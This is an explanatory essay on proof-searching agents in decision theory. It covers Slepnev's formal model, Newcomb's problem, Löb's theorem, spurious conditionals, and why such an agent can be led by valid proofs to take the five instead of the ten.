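# Choosing actions by proof search: what an agent can prove from the premise that it acts

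## What is the model, and what logic does it rest on?

A proof-searching agent is a computer program that chooses an action by looking for mathematical proofs about itself. It can read its own source code and that of the world that contains it. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take action a, the result is u", then takes the action with the best result it has proved. The model belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another, and uses mathematical logic. Slepnev (2010) gave the first exact statement of the model in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

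The usual way to make a good decision is to work out the utility of each available action (a number that measures how good the outcome would be) and take the action with the highest utility. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows that this method is unclear when the decision procedure and its environment are both deterministic. The procedure will then select exactly one action, so it is not obvious which other actions it "could have taken", or what the world would look like if it did something that it does not do.

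A video game player does not have this difficulty. The game is a function from button presses to pictures, and the player is outside it and can compare the results of different inputs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this player with an agent that is part of its own environment. Such an agent has no function to give inputs to, because its action is one more fact about the environment.

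Probability theory does not remove the problem. If the agent knows that it will not take action a, then P(a) = 0, so the probability of an outcome given a, P(outcome and a) / P(a), is 0/0, which is undefined.

Another approach is to imagine the world exactly as it will be at the moment of choice, with only the agent's action changed. Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academic philosophers, works roughly this way. It always gives an answer, but a questionable one when the world contains a second copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other program cooperates with some fixed probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so defecting is better for every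 p. But the two programs cannot act differently, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each. Many decision theorists accept defection even here. Those who do not need a way to work out what would follow if the program returned a different value in every place where that value matters.

### Two programs and Newcomb's problem

Slepnev reduced the situation to two programs. The agent program A returns an integer that stands for an action. The world program U calls A and returns a utility. Neither program takes any input, and A can read the source code of both. "A()" and "U()" stand for the values the programs return. Nothing in the model is random, and A lacks only the results of calculations it has not yet done.

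A can work with its own source code through a technique called quining, which avoids the infinite regress of a program containing a full copy of itself, including a copy of the copy. The program stores a piece of text and an instruction to combine that text with a quotation of it. An English version is: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quotation. In the same way, A can assemble its own source code in memory and treat it as data. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique to let an agent and a universe refer to each other.

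Slepnev's example of a world is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A person faces two boxes. One holds 1,000. The other holds either 1,000,000 or nothing, and the person may take both boxes or only the uncertain one. A reliable predictor has already put the 1,000,000 in place if, and only if, it forecast that the person would leave the 1,000 behind. As a program, with action 1 for "take only the uncertain box" and action 2 for "take both", the problem looks like this:

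```
define U():
    small = 1000
    if A() = 2:  large = 0
    else:        large = 1000000
    if A() = 2:  return large + small
    else:        return large
```

The first test of A() is the prediction and the second is the choice. The predictor needs no special powers, because it forecasts the action by running the same program. The contents of the boxes and the choice are both determined by A(), so A() = 1 goes with a utility of 1,000,000 and A() = 2 with 1,000. A person who treats the contents as already settled will reason that taking both boxes always adds 1,000, and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

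One reader of the post asked why proofs were necessary. The agent could replace every call to A in the text of U with the number 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and pick the better number. This works for the program above, and Slepnev admitted that his own method adds little in such cases. Proofs matter when U does not contain A by name. In a variant that Vladimir Nesov described in the discussion, U calls two other programs, agent1 and agent2, while A knows its own code in a third form, so there is no call to A to replace. But if A can prove that agent1 and agent2 return the same value as A, it can still derive what follows from each action. A can thus infer how the world depends on it, without anyone marking that dependence in advance.

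The model's one restriction on the utility U is that it may depend on the value A returns, but not on how A arrives at it. If U could also depend on A's code or the number of steps it computes, it could penalize one particular agent whatever that agent did, and no design for A would do well in every world.

### The algorithm

The agent searches for proofs in a fixed formal system S and examines only proofs up to a fixed maximum length L.

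1. Generate every string of symbols up to length L.
2. Check each string to see whether it is a valid proof in S.
3. If it is a proof of a statement "A()=a → U()=u", for some action a and some number u, record the pair (a, u).
4. When no strings remain, find the recorded pair with the largest u and return its a.

In Newcomb's problem, "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000" both have short proofs. The agent records both statements and returns 1, provided the search finds no such statement with a higher value of U().

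The search always ends, because there are only finitely many strings up to any given length. It ends even though U calls A, because A only reads U's text and never runs it. A commenter who had assumed that A simulates the world worried that two identical agents would wait for each other in an endless loop, but Slepnev replied that no such loop can arise. The search can end without recording any pairs. The post doesn't cover this case, but in the comments Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

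Slepnev himself called the procedure "completely impractical", because there are far too many strings to search. With an alphabet of 256 characters, there are 65,536 strings of length two and more than 10^240 of length one hundred. The model is meant to define exactly what it means to compare actions when only one of them will ever occur. Slepnev claimed priority only for this formalization. It builds on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which builds on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that an agent should pick the policy whose selection by its algorithm has the best consequences. UDT in turn builds on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

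### Formal systems and proofs

The algorithm depends on what S can prove. A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules of inference, which produce new statements from old ones. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, gives (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) as a possible axiom. The most common rule is modus ponens, which produces Q from P and "if P then Q".

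A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. The last statement is the theorem. For example, the three lines "P", "if P then Q", "Q" form a proof of Q in any system that has the first two as axioms. Checking a proof requires only comparing symbols, not understanding them, so a program can do it. Fenner estimates that a student who did well in a compilers course could write the checker in a few weeks.

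In most work on this agent, S is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms for zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that induction supplies infinitely many axioms, one for each property the language can express, but that a machine can still recognize each one.

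PA is a theory of numbers, but it can express statements about programs because numbers can encode texts and the successive states of a computation. A statement such as "A()=1" therefore has an exact translation into arithmetic. PA can also prove the output of any program that halts, if necessary by tracing the run step by step.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, such as "A()=1" and "A() is not 1". It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger requirement, and a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system could prove that a certain program halts when the program in fact runs forever, yet never contradict itself, because it cannot prove that the program runs forever.

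### The conditional, and what follows from a false premise

The arrow in "A()=a → U()=u" is the material conditional of elementary logic. Under the rule given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, "if P, Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and true otherwise, which is equivalent to "not P, or Q". So "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 is an even number" is true simply because 2 + 2 is not 5.

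The material conditional is a poor fit for what a person means by "if" when weighing options. As W. V. Quine pointed out in 1950, a counterfactual such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" has a false premise, so it always comes out true when read as a material conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* calls this result obviously inadequate. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the apparent paradoxes come from using the connective to express counterfactual dependence, when it only records which facts vary together. That argument may well save the connective for logic, but it makes the difficulty worse for a theory of choice, since a decision seems to require counterfactual dependence.

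Under this rule, if A returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, then "A()=2 → U()=1,000" is true, but so are "A()=2 → U()=0" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000". Truth alone does not distinguish between them. An example from the discussion of Slepnev's post shows how an agent that relies on truth could choose badly. Let U return 1,000 if A() = 1 and otherwise 5, and suppose that A gets its conditionals from a source that gives only true ones. The source gives "A()=1 → U()=1" and "A()=2 → U()=5", so A compares 1 with 5 and returns 2. Both conditionals are then true, the first because its premise is false, but A gets 5 instead of 1,000. Slepnev responded that the difference between truth and provability seemed to be "the heart of decision theory".

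His agent therefore acts only on what it can prove. This is a stricter test, because S has to derive the conditional from its axioms and the two source codes, and most true conditionals have no such derivation within the limit L. In Newcomb's problem, if A() = 2, the program sets the large amount to 0 and returns 0 + 1,000. This proves A()=2 → U()=1,000 without referring to how A reaches its decision.

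Proof has its own loophole, however, because a contradiction implies everything. Suppose a system has proved both P and "not P". From P it can prove "P or Q" for any Q, since an "or" statement needs only one true half. But "not P" rules out the first half, so Q must hold. An inconsistent system therefore proves every statement in its language, including 0 = 1. A consistent system can reason the same way from an assumption it can refute. PA proves "2 + 2 is not 5", so it can also prove "if 2 + 2 = 5, then Q" for any Q. Similarly, if S can prove that A() is not 2, it can prove "A()=2 → U()=u" for every number u. Such a conditional is spurious, meaning that it is provable but doesn't indicate what action 2 would bring about.

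### What a system can prove about its own proofs

The agent's behaviour depends on which proofs exist, so reasoning about the agent in S requires reasoning about proofs in S. Proofs are texts, and texts can be encoded as numbers, so "the number p encodes a proof of the statement P" is a statement of arithmetic. So is "there is some p that encodes a proof of P", which is usually abbreviated □P and read as "P is provable in S". For example, □(2+2=4) means that some number encodes a proof of 2+2=4, which is true and which PA can prove.

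For PA, and for other systems of at least its strength, provability obeys three rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the Löb conditions:

- If S proves P, then S proves □P.
- S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). In words, if an implication and its premise are both provable, the conclusion is provable.
- S proves □P → □□P. Whatever is provable is provably provable.

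Statements can also refer to themselves, by a similar trick to quining. For any property that S can express, there is a sentence G such that S proves "G holds if and only if G has that property". Fenner builds G from a program that takes a formula with a blank and fills the blank with a quotation of that formula. If the property is "not provable in S", G is the sentence Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that a consistent system of this kind can neither prove nor disprove some statements.

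Let ⊥ stand for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, so that "not □⊥" expresses the consistency of S. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if S is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, S does not prove this statement. PA, for instance, cannot prove that no proof of 0 = 1 exists in PA. That gives no reason to doubt PA, since stronger theories do prove it consistent, and an inconsistent system would prove its own consistency because it proves everything. The theorem matters for the agent because, to predict its own choice, A would have to show that its search will not find another proof with a higher utility, and in Slepnev's view this amounts to assuming that its proof system is consistent.

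Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. The formula □P → P means "if P is provable, then P is true". PA proves this formula only for those P that it proves anyway, even though anyone who trusts PA believes the formula for every P. For example, PA does not prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", because by the theorem it would then prove 2 + 2 = 5. Gödel's theorem is a special case. A comment on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains this by noting that to deny a statement is to claim that it implies something false. So a system that proved its own consistency, and with it that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof, would also prove □P → P for this P, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 2 + 2 = 5.

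The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains Löb's theorem by comparing it with a well-known paradox. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then what it asserts holds, and so does its premise, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what C asserts, so C is true, and Santa Claus exists. In ordinary language, something must have gone wrong. Arithmetic escapes the paradox because it cannot express "true" for its own sentences. It can express "provable", and the argument still works with that word in place of "true", except for the step from "P is provable" to P. The hypothesis of Löb's theorem, □P → P, supplies this step, and the conclusion P follows.

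The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is hard to establish for ordinary statements of arithmetic, but it can be easy to establish for statements about a proof-searching agent. Suppose that a program takes action 1 whenever it finds a proof of P, the statement that it takes action 1. If P is provable and the search is long enough to reach the proof, the program finds it and takes action 1, which makes P true. S can follow this reasoning from the source code, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, S then proves P, and the program takes action 1 with no further reason for it. In an introduction reproduced in *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Patrick LaVictoire attributes the theorem's frequent appearance in MIRI's papers to this kind of self-reference, which arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The original theorem does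 not account for the length of proofs, whereas A stops at L. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version for bounded search.

The agent can choose only among the conditionals on its list. The list may lack the consequences of the best action because they have no proof within the limit. It may also contain a conditional that S proves for the wrong reason, and the agent has no separate test to detect it. Do proofs from the premise that the agent acts supply enough consequences, and the right ones, for it to choose well?

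## Which consequences of an action can the agent prove?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove the consequences of both actions from the source code of U alone. If A() = 1, both tests in U fail because 1 is not 2. The first failure sets the large amount to 1,000,000, and the second makes U return only that amount. This proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. If A() = 2, both tests succeed, and U returns 0 + 1,000. Neither proof uses the code of A, so both would remain valid if any other program replaced it.

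If both proofs fit within L and S is sound, A returns 1 and receives 1,000,000. A takes the action with the highest utility on its list, which makes the premise of that action's conditional true. Slepnev concluded in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that this conditional must therefore be correct, whatever the status of the others. Suppose that A returned 2. Its list contains 1,000,000 for action 1, so the utility listed for action 2 would have to be at least as high, and U would return it. But U returns only 1,000 when A() = 2, so A must return 1.

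### Why no rival value appears

A reader of the post spelled out a stronger result, that A finds no other utility for either action:

1. Suppose that A also finds a proof of A()=2 → U()=2,000.
2. U() cannot be both 1,000 and 2,000, so S proves that A() is not 2.
3. A false premise implies anything, so S proves A()=2 → U()=u for every number u, including numbers far above 1,000,000.
4. A records one of these conditionals and returns 2.
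5. S has then proved a falsehood, namely that A() is not 2, and a sound system cannot do that.

The same steps rule out a second value for action 1, so A compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 rather than with an arbitrary number. Consistency would be enough for this result. A halts, so PA can prove its output, and if the result failed, S would prove both that A() is 2 and that it is not. Steps 2 and 3 make the proofs a little longer, so the argument covers only rival values whose proofs are somewhat shorter than L.

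*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives the argument for an agent with no limit on proof length. This agent consults a provability oracle, an imagined device that correctly determines whether S proves a statement, and it first takes any action that S proves it will not take. If S proved both A()=1 → U()=42 and A()=1 → U()=1,000,000, it would prove that A() is not 1. The agent would then return 1, so S would have proved something false. Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. To derive this agent's output, S may have to prove that some other statement has no proof, which amounts to proving its own consistency. S could therefore prove that A() is not 1 without also proving that A() is 1.

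### Why the agent cannot make the argument itself

These arguments predict A's choice from its source code, which A can read. Another reader asked why A could not follow the same reasoning to prove that it returns 1, and therefore that it does not take action 2.

The obstacle is the assumption that S is consistent. Once A has found 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, it still has to exclude a further proof that action 2 yields more. The discussion under Slepnev's 2010 post illustrates this with a game in which an agent has proved "if I cooperate, I get 5" and "if I defect, I get 2". The agent will cooperate, but if its proof system were inconsistent, the search might also find "if I defect, I get 42". S cannot exclude this without proving its own consistency. Someone outside the program can use a stronger theory. In the comments on the 2011 post, one participant suggests that the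 argument about an agent using PA is probably valid in something like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

For the agent with a length limit, A()=1 is true and provable in S, since a complete trace of the agent's run is a proof of it. But the run includes a check of every string up to length L, so the trace is far longer than L and the agent never reaches it. Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) therefore distinguishes what is true, what is provable from a theory, and what the agent proves before it has to stop.

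If A proved its own action with time left to search, it would not take that action. From A()=1 it would derive that A() is not 2, prove that A()=2 implies an enormous utility, and return 2. Nesov shows that knowing the outcome would cause a similar problem. Suppose A has proved U()=1,000 and then proves A()=1 → U()=500. A()=1 now implies two different utilities, so S refutes it and proves A()=1 → U()=100,000. If A finds no higher utility for another action, it takes action 1, which S has refuted. A consistent S therefore contains no such pair of proofs that the search could easily find.

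One commenter on the 2010 post tried adding the agent's rule of choice to the theory as an axiom. In the numbering used here, the axiom says that if A()=1 → U()=u, A()=2 → U()=v and u is greater than v, then A() is not 2, and likewise with the actions exchanged. From the two conditionals of Newcomb's problem, the theory now proves that A() is not 2, and hence that A() is 1. But if A() is not 2, then A()=2 → U()=1,000,000,000 also holds. Applying the axiom to this new conditional gives that A() is not 1, which is a contradiction. Nesov replied that the rule connecting proofs to actions must stay outside the theory in which the agent looks for proofs. A programmer can use the rule to check the agent's behaviour, but the agent cannot use it to work out what depends on its choice.

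### Why truth is not enough

Every conditional about an action that A does not take is true, because its premise is false. A source of only true conditionals can therefore lead A to the 5 in the world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 otherwise. The reader who constructed that example was considering a broader design, in which A gets the probability of each conditional from a function and then maximizes expected utility. The example shows that penalizing the function whenever it gives a high probability to a false statement is not an adequate test. If the function gives 99% to both "A()=1 → U()=1" and "A()=2 → U()=5", A returns 2 and both statements are true, so such a module can, as Slepnev observed, be both entirely truthful and evil.

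Requiring a proof blocks this failure. The conditional A()=1 → U()=1 is true only because A returns 2, and A cannot prove this while it is still searching. S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000 from the text of U. If S also proved A()=1 → U()=1, S would prove A()≠1. S could then prove that action 1 yields any utility at all, and A would take action 1.

The guarantee covers only the conditional for the action that A takes. If the search finds 5 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, A will take action 2 and get 1,000. As the same reader pointed out, no similar guarantee supports the claim that A would have got 5 from action 1. In Slepnev's model, that claim has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found the theorem. Whether the theorem sensibly describes the untaken action depends on how S proved it.

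### Controlling a program that has no inputs

The simplest consequences are those that S can read off at the places where U calls A, as in Newcomb's problem. It is tempting to think of these calls as inputs to U. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that they are not. One can replace each call with the full text of A, and the result is a program with no parameters at all, whose code completely fixes its output. Nesov calls this a constant program, and his question is how an agent could control one. He modifies Newcomb's problem so that the predictor is a separate program P:

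```
define U():
    small = 1000
    if P() = 2:  large = 0
    else:        large = 1000000
    if A() = 2:  return large + small
    else:        return large
```

P returns the same value as A, but its code can be entirely different. Someone who thinks A affects the outcome only through the visible call to A will regard the large amount as fixed. They will conclude that action 2 always adds 1,000 and take both boxes. The proof-searching agent has no reason to favour the visible call. If S proves P() = A(), then A()=1 implies P()=1, so the large amount is 1,000,000 and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Without this lemma, A could prove only that action 1 brings either 0 or 1,000,000, which is not a statement of the form it looks for.

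S can sometimes prove that two programs return the same value without finding out what that value is. For example, if P is a copy of A with different variable names, S can prove that the two runs correspond step by step. A reader of the 2011 post suggested that a genuine consequence might be one that S can prove without any knowledge of A. That condition may be sufficient, but it cannot be necessary, because the proof that P and A agree uses the code of A.

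Nesov also warns against writing the problem as a function U(action), with the agent's choice as an explicit parameter and P still inside. This doesn't change the problem, but it makes one dependence look more important than the other. He advises replacing the parameter with the original call to A, ignoring where the parts were joined, and deriving every dependence from the resulting constant program.

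It is still puzzling how A can influence U's output when that output is already determined. Nesov answers that A does not know the output and usually cannot derive "A()=1", but can make that statement true by returning 1. Whatever S derives from the statement then becomes true as well. He calls this influence "ambient control" because the agent has no given location in the world and has to work out where its decision matters. He calls a set of conditionals that justifies an action a "moral argument".

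In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, Nesov describes the result of this work as a function F from actions to utilities. The agent must prove that F(A()) = U() and, for each available action x, that F(x) = z for some definite utility z. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. Without the second requirement, a function that gave the actual utility for every input would also qualify, but it would be useless because the agent cannot work out its value. Any two functions that meet both requirements agree on all available actions. If F and G differed at x, then A()=x would imply two different utilities, and S would refute x. Ordinary decision theory assumes such a function at the start, whereas here the agent has to find it. The function is constant in some worlds. For example, if S proves U()=7 outright, every action has the consequence 7.

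Soares and Fallenstein apply the same method to a case of blackmail. A researcher who has the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost the agent 150 million unless it pays 100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions, are 0 for no blackmail, -100 for paying and -150 for refusing after the virus is out. If A() = Refuse, the researcher's copy of the program also refuses and there is no blackmail, so S proves A()=Refuse → U()=0. An agent that pays cannot get 0. The search starts with the best outcome, finds the proof for Refuse, and returns that action.

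Soares and Fallenstein favor proof search because nobody has to locate the agent in the world beforehand. A method that represents the world as a diagram of causes and algorithms would have to recognize every copy of the agent, even one written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. They write that some proof will identify the agent however the world contains it. This is optimistic for an agent that searches only proofs up to a certain length. Two halting programs with equal outputs always have a proof of equality, but the only such proof may be a trace of both runs, and A cannot complete a trace of its own run. Slepnev called the requirement that S can derive the equivalence "a very strong condition".

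### Consequences of a refuted action

A different kind of provable conditional carries no information about the world. Soares and Fallenstein consider a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and this agent program:

```
define A():
    return Low
```

PA proves that A() is not Med, so it also proves A()=Med → U()=3. This conditional is spurious, because U is defined to return 2 for Med. A procedure that looks for this program's best provable outcome may still recommend Med over High.

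In this example, one program searches for proofs about another, which returns Low whatever is proved about it, so a refutation of Med causes no conflict. When an agent searches for proofs about its own actions, a refuted action gets the highest utility on the list, so the agent takes it and the refutation is false. For this reason Slepnev limited his 2010 claim to an agent's reasoning about itself, and warned that the same method "will fail miserably" when A applies it to another agent. Soares and Fallenstein take the example as a sign that the premise "A() = a" may be the wrong starting point for some programs. They ask how complex a decision algorithm must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

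An agent that reasons about itself has this protection only if it chooses an action once it has proved that it won't take it. An agent that keeps the first utility it finds for each action may record a low, spurious value and never look for a higher one.

### Consequences that are out of reach

A conditional can be true, informative and still missing from the agent's list. For example:

```
define U():
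    if A() = 1:  return 5
    if digit number N of pi is even:  return 10
    return 0
```

Suppose that N is very large and the digit is even. Then A()=2 → U()=10 describes what action 2 would bring, and PA proves it. But unless there is a shortcut, the proof contains the whole calculation of the digit. If that calculation does not fit within L, A records only the 5 and returns 1. A larger L would help, but not in a world that has access to an oracle and sets U() according to a statement that S cannot decide, such as the consistency of PA.

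The form of the conditional also leaves gaps, because the agent looks only for exact utilities. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) points out that the oracle-based agent of Slepnev (cousin_it is his forum name) relies on an unstated assumption that it can always decide which of two utilities is larger. The assumption holds for whole numbers and fractions but not for real numbers in general. A program can define a real number by producing ever closer approximations to it, and if two such numbers are equal, no finite number of approximations will show that they are.

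Randomness can also prevent the agent from identifying a good policy. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent needs a proof that the policy leads to a good outcome, and there may be no such proof in a random world.

In the comments on the 2010 post, Nesov suggested that an agent with partial knowledge could look for proofs of "if X and A()=a, then U()=u", where X is an unproved assumption, and give a utility less weight the longer its X is. Slepnev replied that X could be "false", a very short assumption from which every utility follows, and Nesov conceded the point. One other participant proposed a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and another proposed taking the assumptions from facts that U computes, but neither developed the idea into an algorithm.

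### Games in which no utility is provable

Consequences can also be absent because they depend on another agent whose choice S cannot derive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 1 for "cooperate" and 2 for "defect", the world program is:

```
define U():
    if A() = 1 and B() = 1:  return 2
    if A() = 1 and B() = 2:  return 0
    if A() = 2 and B() = 1:  return 3
    return 1
```

If B is a copy of A, then S proves B() = A(). It follows that A gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so both programs cooperate. Slepnev writes that a slight asymmetry in the payoffs "breaks everything". Suppose B has the same design but gets 2.1 for mutual cooperation. B then searches for proofs about a different utility, so its code is no longer a copy of A's. S still proves that A gets either 2 or 0 if it cooperates and either 3 or 1 if it defects, but the proof that gave an exact payoff for each action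 no longer works.

One reader hoped to restore the link with Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement that A() = B(). By the theorem, if S could prove □E → E, it would prove E. The reader argued that if E has a short proof, both programs find it and derive that cooperation leads to mutual cooperation and defection to mutual defection. Both prefer mutual cooperation, so both cooperate, and E is true. Slepnev located the error in the step to "both cooperate". Proving this step in S requires proving that neither search will find an even higher utility for defection, and S cannot prove that without assuming its own consistency. The limit on self-prediction therefore also limits what two such agents can prove about each other.

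An earlier program by Slepnev avoids this problem. It cooperates as soon as it finds a proof that the two players act alike, so predicting its behaviour requires showing only that some proof exists, not that others are absent. But this program has a built-in preference for cooperation and does not compare utilities. Slepnev doubted that a pure utility maximizer could handle games in general. If one could, playing it against itself would define a single correct outcome for every bargaining problem, which he thought the game theory literature made extremely unlikely.

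The agent needs some rule for actions without a provable utility. The 2011 version gives up if any action lacks a proof. A reader suggested that the agent should instead count such an action as worth 0 and take another action if it can prove that the other action has positive utility. Slepnev agreed that this would run, but he did not want to call the result optimal, because worlds where some action lacks a proof often come from asymmetric games, for which he had no good solution. It can also be hard to tell whether the proofs exist. When a reader asked how the 2011 agent would fare against an opponent that cooperates only if both make the same move, Slepnev sketched an eight-step argument that his agent would find no complete set of proofs, but the reader who had asked then found a fatal mistake in the argument.

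### Would it be simpler to substitute each action?

A seems able to avoid much of this difficulty by substituting a constant for each call to itself, which works well when all the calls are visible. In the version with the separate predictor P, if A substitutes a constant at the visible call but leaves P alone, it treats the prediction as fixed and finds that action 2 always pays 1,000 more. If A instead tries to run P to find out the prediction, and P is a copy of A that tries the same thing, neither run ever ends.

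A more careful substitution would also replace the copies, but then A has to find them. Slepnev explains in a comment under the 2011 post that A does not get the code of U divided into A and everything else, and that nobody knows how to "factor" one program by another. Nesov adds that anyone who could find all instances of the agent and operate on them would already have solved the problem. Proof search overcomes at least part of this difficulty. If someone rewrites U as a scrambled program that S can prove equivalent to it, A can discover the equivalence and choose as before. Substitution is better when the copies are clearly marked, but proof search can also handle hidden copies when S has a short enough proof.

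### Worlds in which enough is provable

Two conditions remove most of the gaps. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) writes A(U) for the action that agent A takes in world U, and U(A) for the resulting utility. A world is *behavioural* if its utility depends only on the action, as Slepnev's model requires, so any two agents that act alike in it receive the same utility. A commenter on the 2010 post gave the example of an agent that writes a number on a sheet of paper. The world is behavioural if the utility depends only on the number, but not if good handwriting is also rewarded.

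Under this condition, the utility of an action a is whatever U returns for any agent that takes a, even if A does not take it. A provable conditional about a is spurious if it gives a different utility. This standard treats U as a program into which different agents can be inserted. Someone must therefore have already marked every place in U where the agent appears, including the predictor's copy, and Nesov's constant programs have no such marks.

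A world is *transparent* if, for every action a, S proves A(U)=a → U(A)=u, where u is the utility that results from a. Newcomb's problem is transparent, and so is a world that tests for each action in turn and returns a fixed utility for it. No one in these discussions could show that the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma is transparent. Benson-Tilsen's agent can use a halting oracle to check which statements PA proves, so in a transparent world it finds at least one utility for every action.

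In a behavioural world, the agent could avoid statements about itself. For each possible policy π, meaning any program that might stand in its place, it could search for proofs of "if π takes action a, the utility is u". Benson-Tilsen grants that this would evaluate the policies correctly, but he keeps the premise "A takes action a" because he wants to understand agents that recognize other copies of themselves by deduction, which is closer to acting on the logical consequences of one's own choice.

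Transparency ensures that the correct conditional for each action has a proof, but it does not rule out proofs of incorrect ones. In Benson-Tilsen's example, the utility is 5 for one action and 10 for the other. Both conditionals follow from the text of U, so the world is transparent. If PA also proved that A does not take the action worth 10, it would prove conditionals assigning that action every other utility, including 0. An agent that found the proof for 0 first could then take the action worth 5.

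## How can a valid proof lead the agent to the worse action?

Discussions of spurious conditionals usually start from the world that pays 5 for one action and 10 for the other, and call it the five-and-ten problem. In the version of Demski and Garrabrant, the agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. With each action named after its payoff, the world program is:

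```
define U():
    if A() = 5:   return 5
    if A() = 10:  return 10
```

Both correct conditionals follow from the text of U, but an agent that knows its own source code may still prove A()=10 → U()=0 and take the 5. The conditional is then true, every step of its proof is valid, and S remains sound.

### The derivation

Suppose the agent searches until it has proved one conditional for each action, then takes the action whose conditional gives the higher utility. Benson-Tilsen derives the agent's choice in nine lines, with an asterisk on the two that require knowing which proof the agent finds first.

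1. S proves A()=5 → U()=5. This follows from the text of U.
2. S proves □(A()=5 → U()=5). Whatever S proves, it also proves to be provable.
3. (\*) S proves that A finds this proof. A therefore records a utility of 5 for action 5.
4. S proves □(A()=5) → □(A()=5). Every statement implies itself. This line introduces the assumption that A()=5 is provable.
5. S proves □(A()=5) → □(A()≠10). A returns only one value, so a proof that it returns 5 extends to a proof that it does not return 10.
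6. S proves □(A()=5) → □(A()=10 → U()=0). Once S has refuted A()=10, that premise implies anything, including a utility of 0.
7. (\*) S proves that if A()=5 is provable, A finds the proof of A()=10 → U()=0. A then records a utility of 0 for action 10.
8. S proves □(A()=5) → A()=5. Under the assumption, A compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
9. S proves A()=5, by Löb's theorem.

Line 8 covers only the case in which A()=5 has a proof. Löb's theorem shows that it does have one, so if S is sound, A returns 5. The agent takes the 5 because it has proved that taking the 10 would give it nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant concede that the argument sounds circular, but it is logically correct. They add that the error is stable, so the agent cannot correct it by learning or thinking more.

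The marked lines are needed because S proves two conflicting conditionals about action 10. One follows from the text of U and gives a utility of 10, and the other follows from the refutation of A()=10 and gives a utility of 0. The agent has to reach the proof of utility 0 before the proof of utility 10, and S has to be able to prove that it will. Benson-Tilsen notes that these two steps cannot always be available. If they were, the same argument with the actions exchanged would prove A()=10, and PA would contradict itself.

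The steps can succeed in his own agent. For each action, it goes through a fixed list of possible utilities and uses a provability oracle to find the first utility for which the conditional from action to utility is provable. It records that utility. Suppose that the list for action 5 begins with 5 and the list for action 10 begins with 0. S can derive this order from the source code, so both marked lines hold and the agent takes the 5. If the list for action 10 began with 10 instead, the agent would immediately record 10 for that action and take the 10.

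### Three ways to use the proofs

The derivation does not work for the agent in Slepnev's 2010 post. That agent keeps the largest utility it finds, so it prefers an action that it has proved it will not take. If A()=5 had a proof somewhat shorter than L, the agent would take the 10. Line 8 therefore fails, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

*5-and-10*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2026, gives an informal argument that seems to threaten this agent too. The argument is that the agent will never take the 5, because 10 is more than 5. "I take the 5" is then false, and since a false statement implies anything, it implies any utility, however high. So the agent should take the 5. The weak point is the claim that the agent will never take the 5. S cannot prove this during the search without proving its own consistency.

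An agent that stops at the first proof it finds for each action can be led to the worse action, but only under some search orders. Demski and Garrabrant expect it to take the 10 in the simple world if it looks at short proofs first, because both correct conditionals have very short proofs. One comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* warns that this becomes less likely as the world gets more complicated. Slepnev used the same stopping rule in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) but added a safeguard. Once the agent has a proof for each action, it runs a second, much longer search for proofs that it does not take a particular action.

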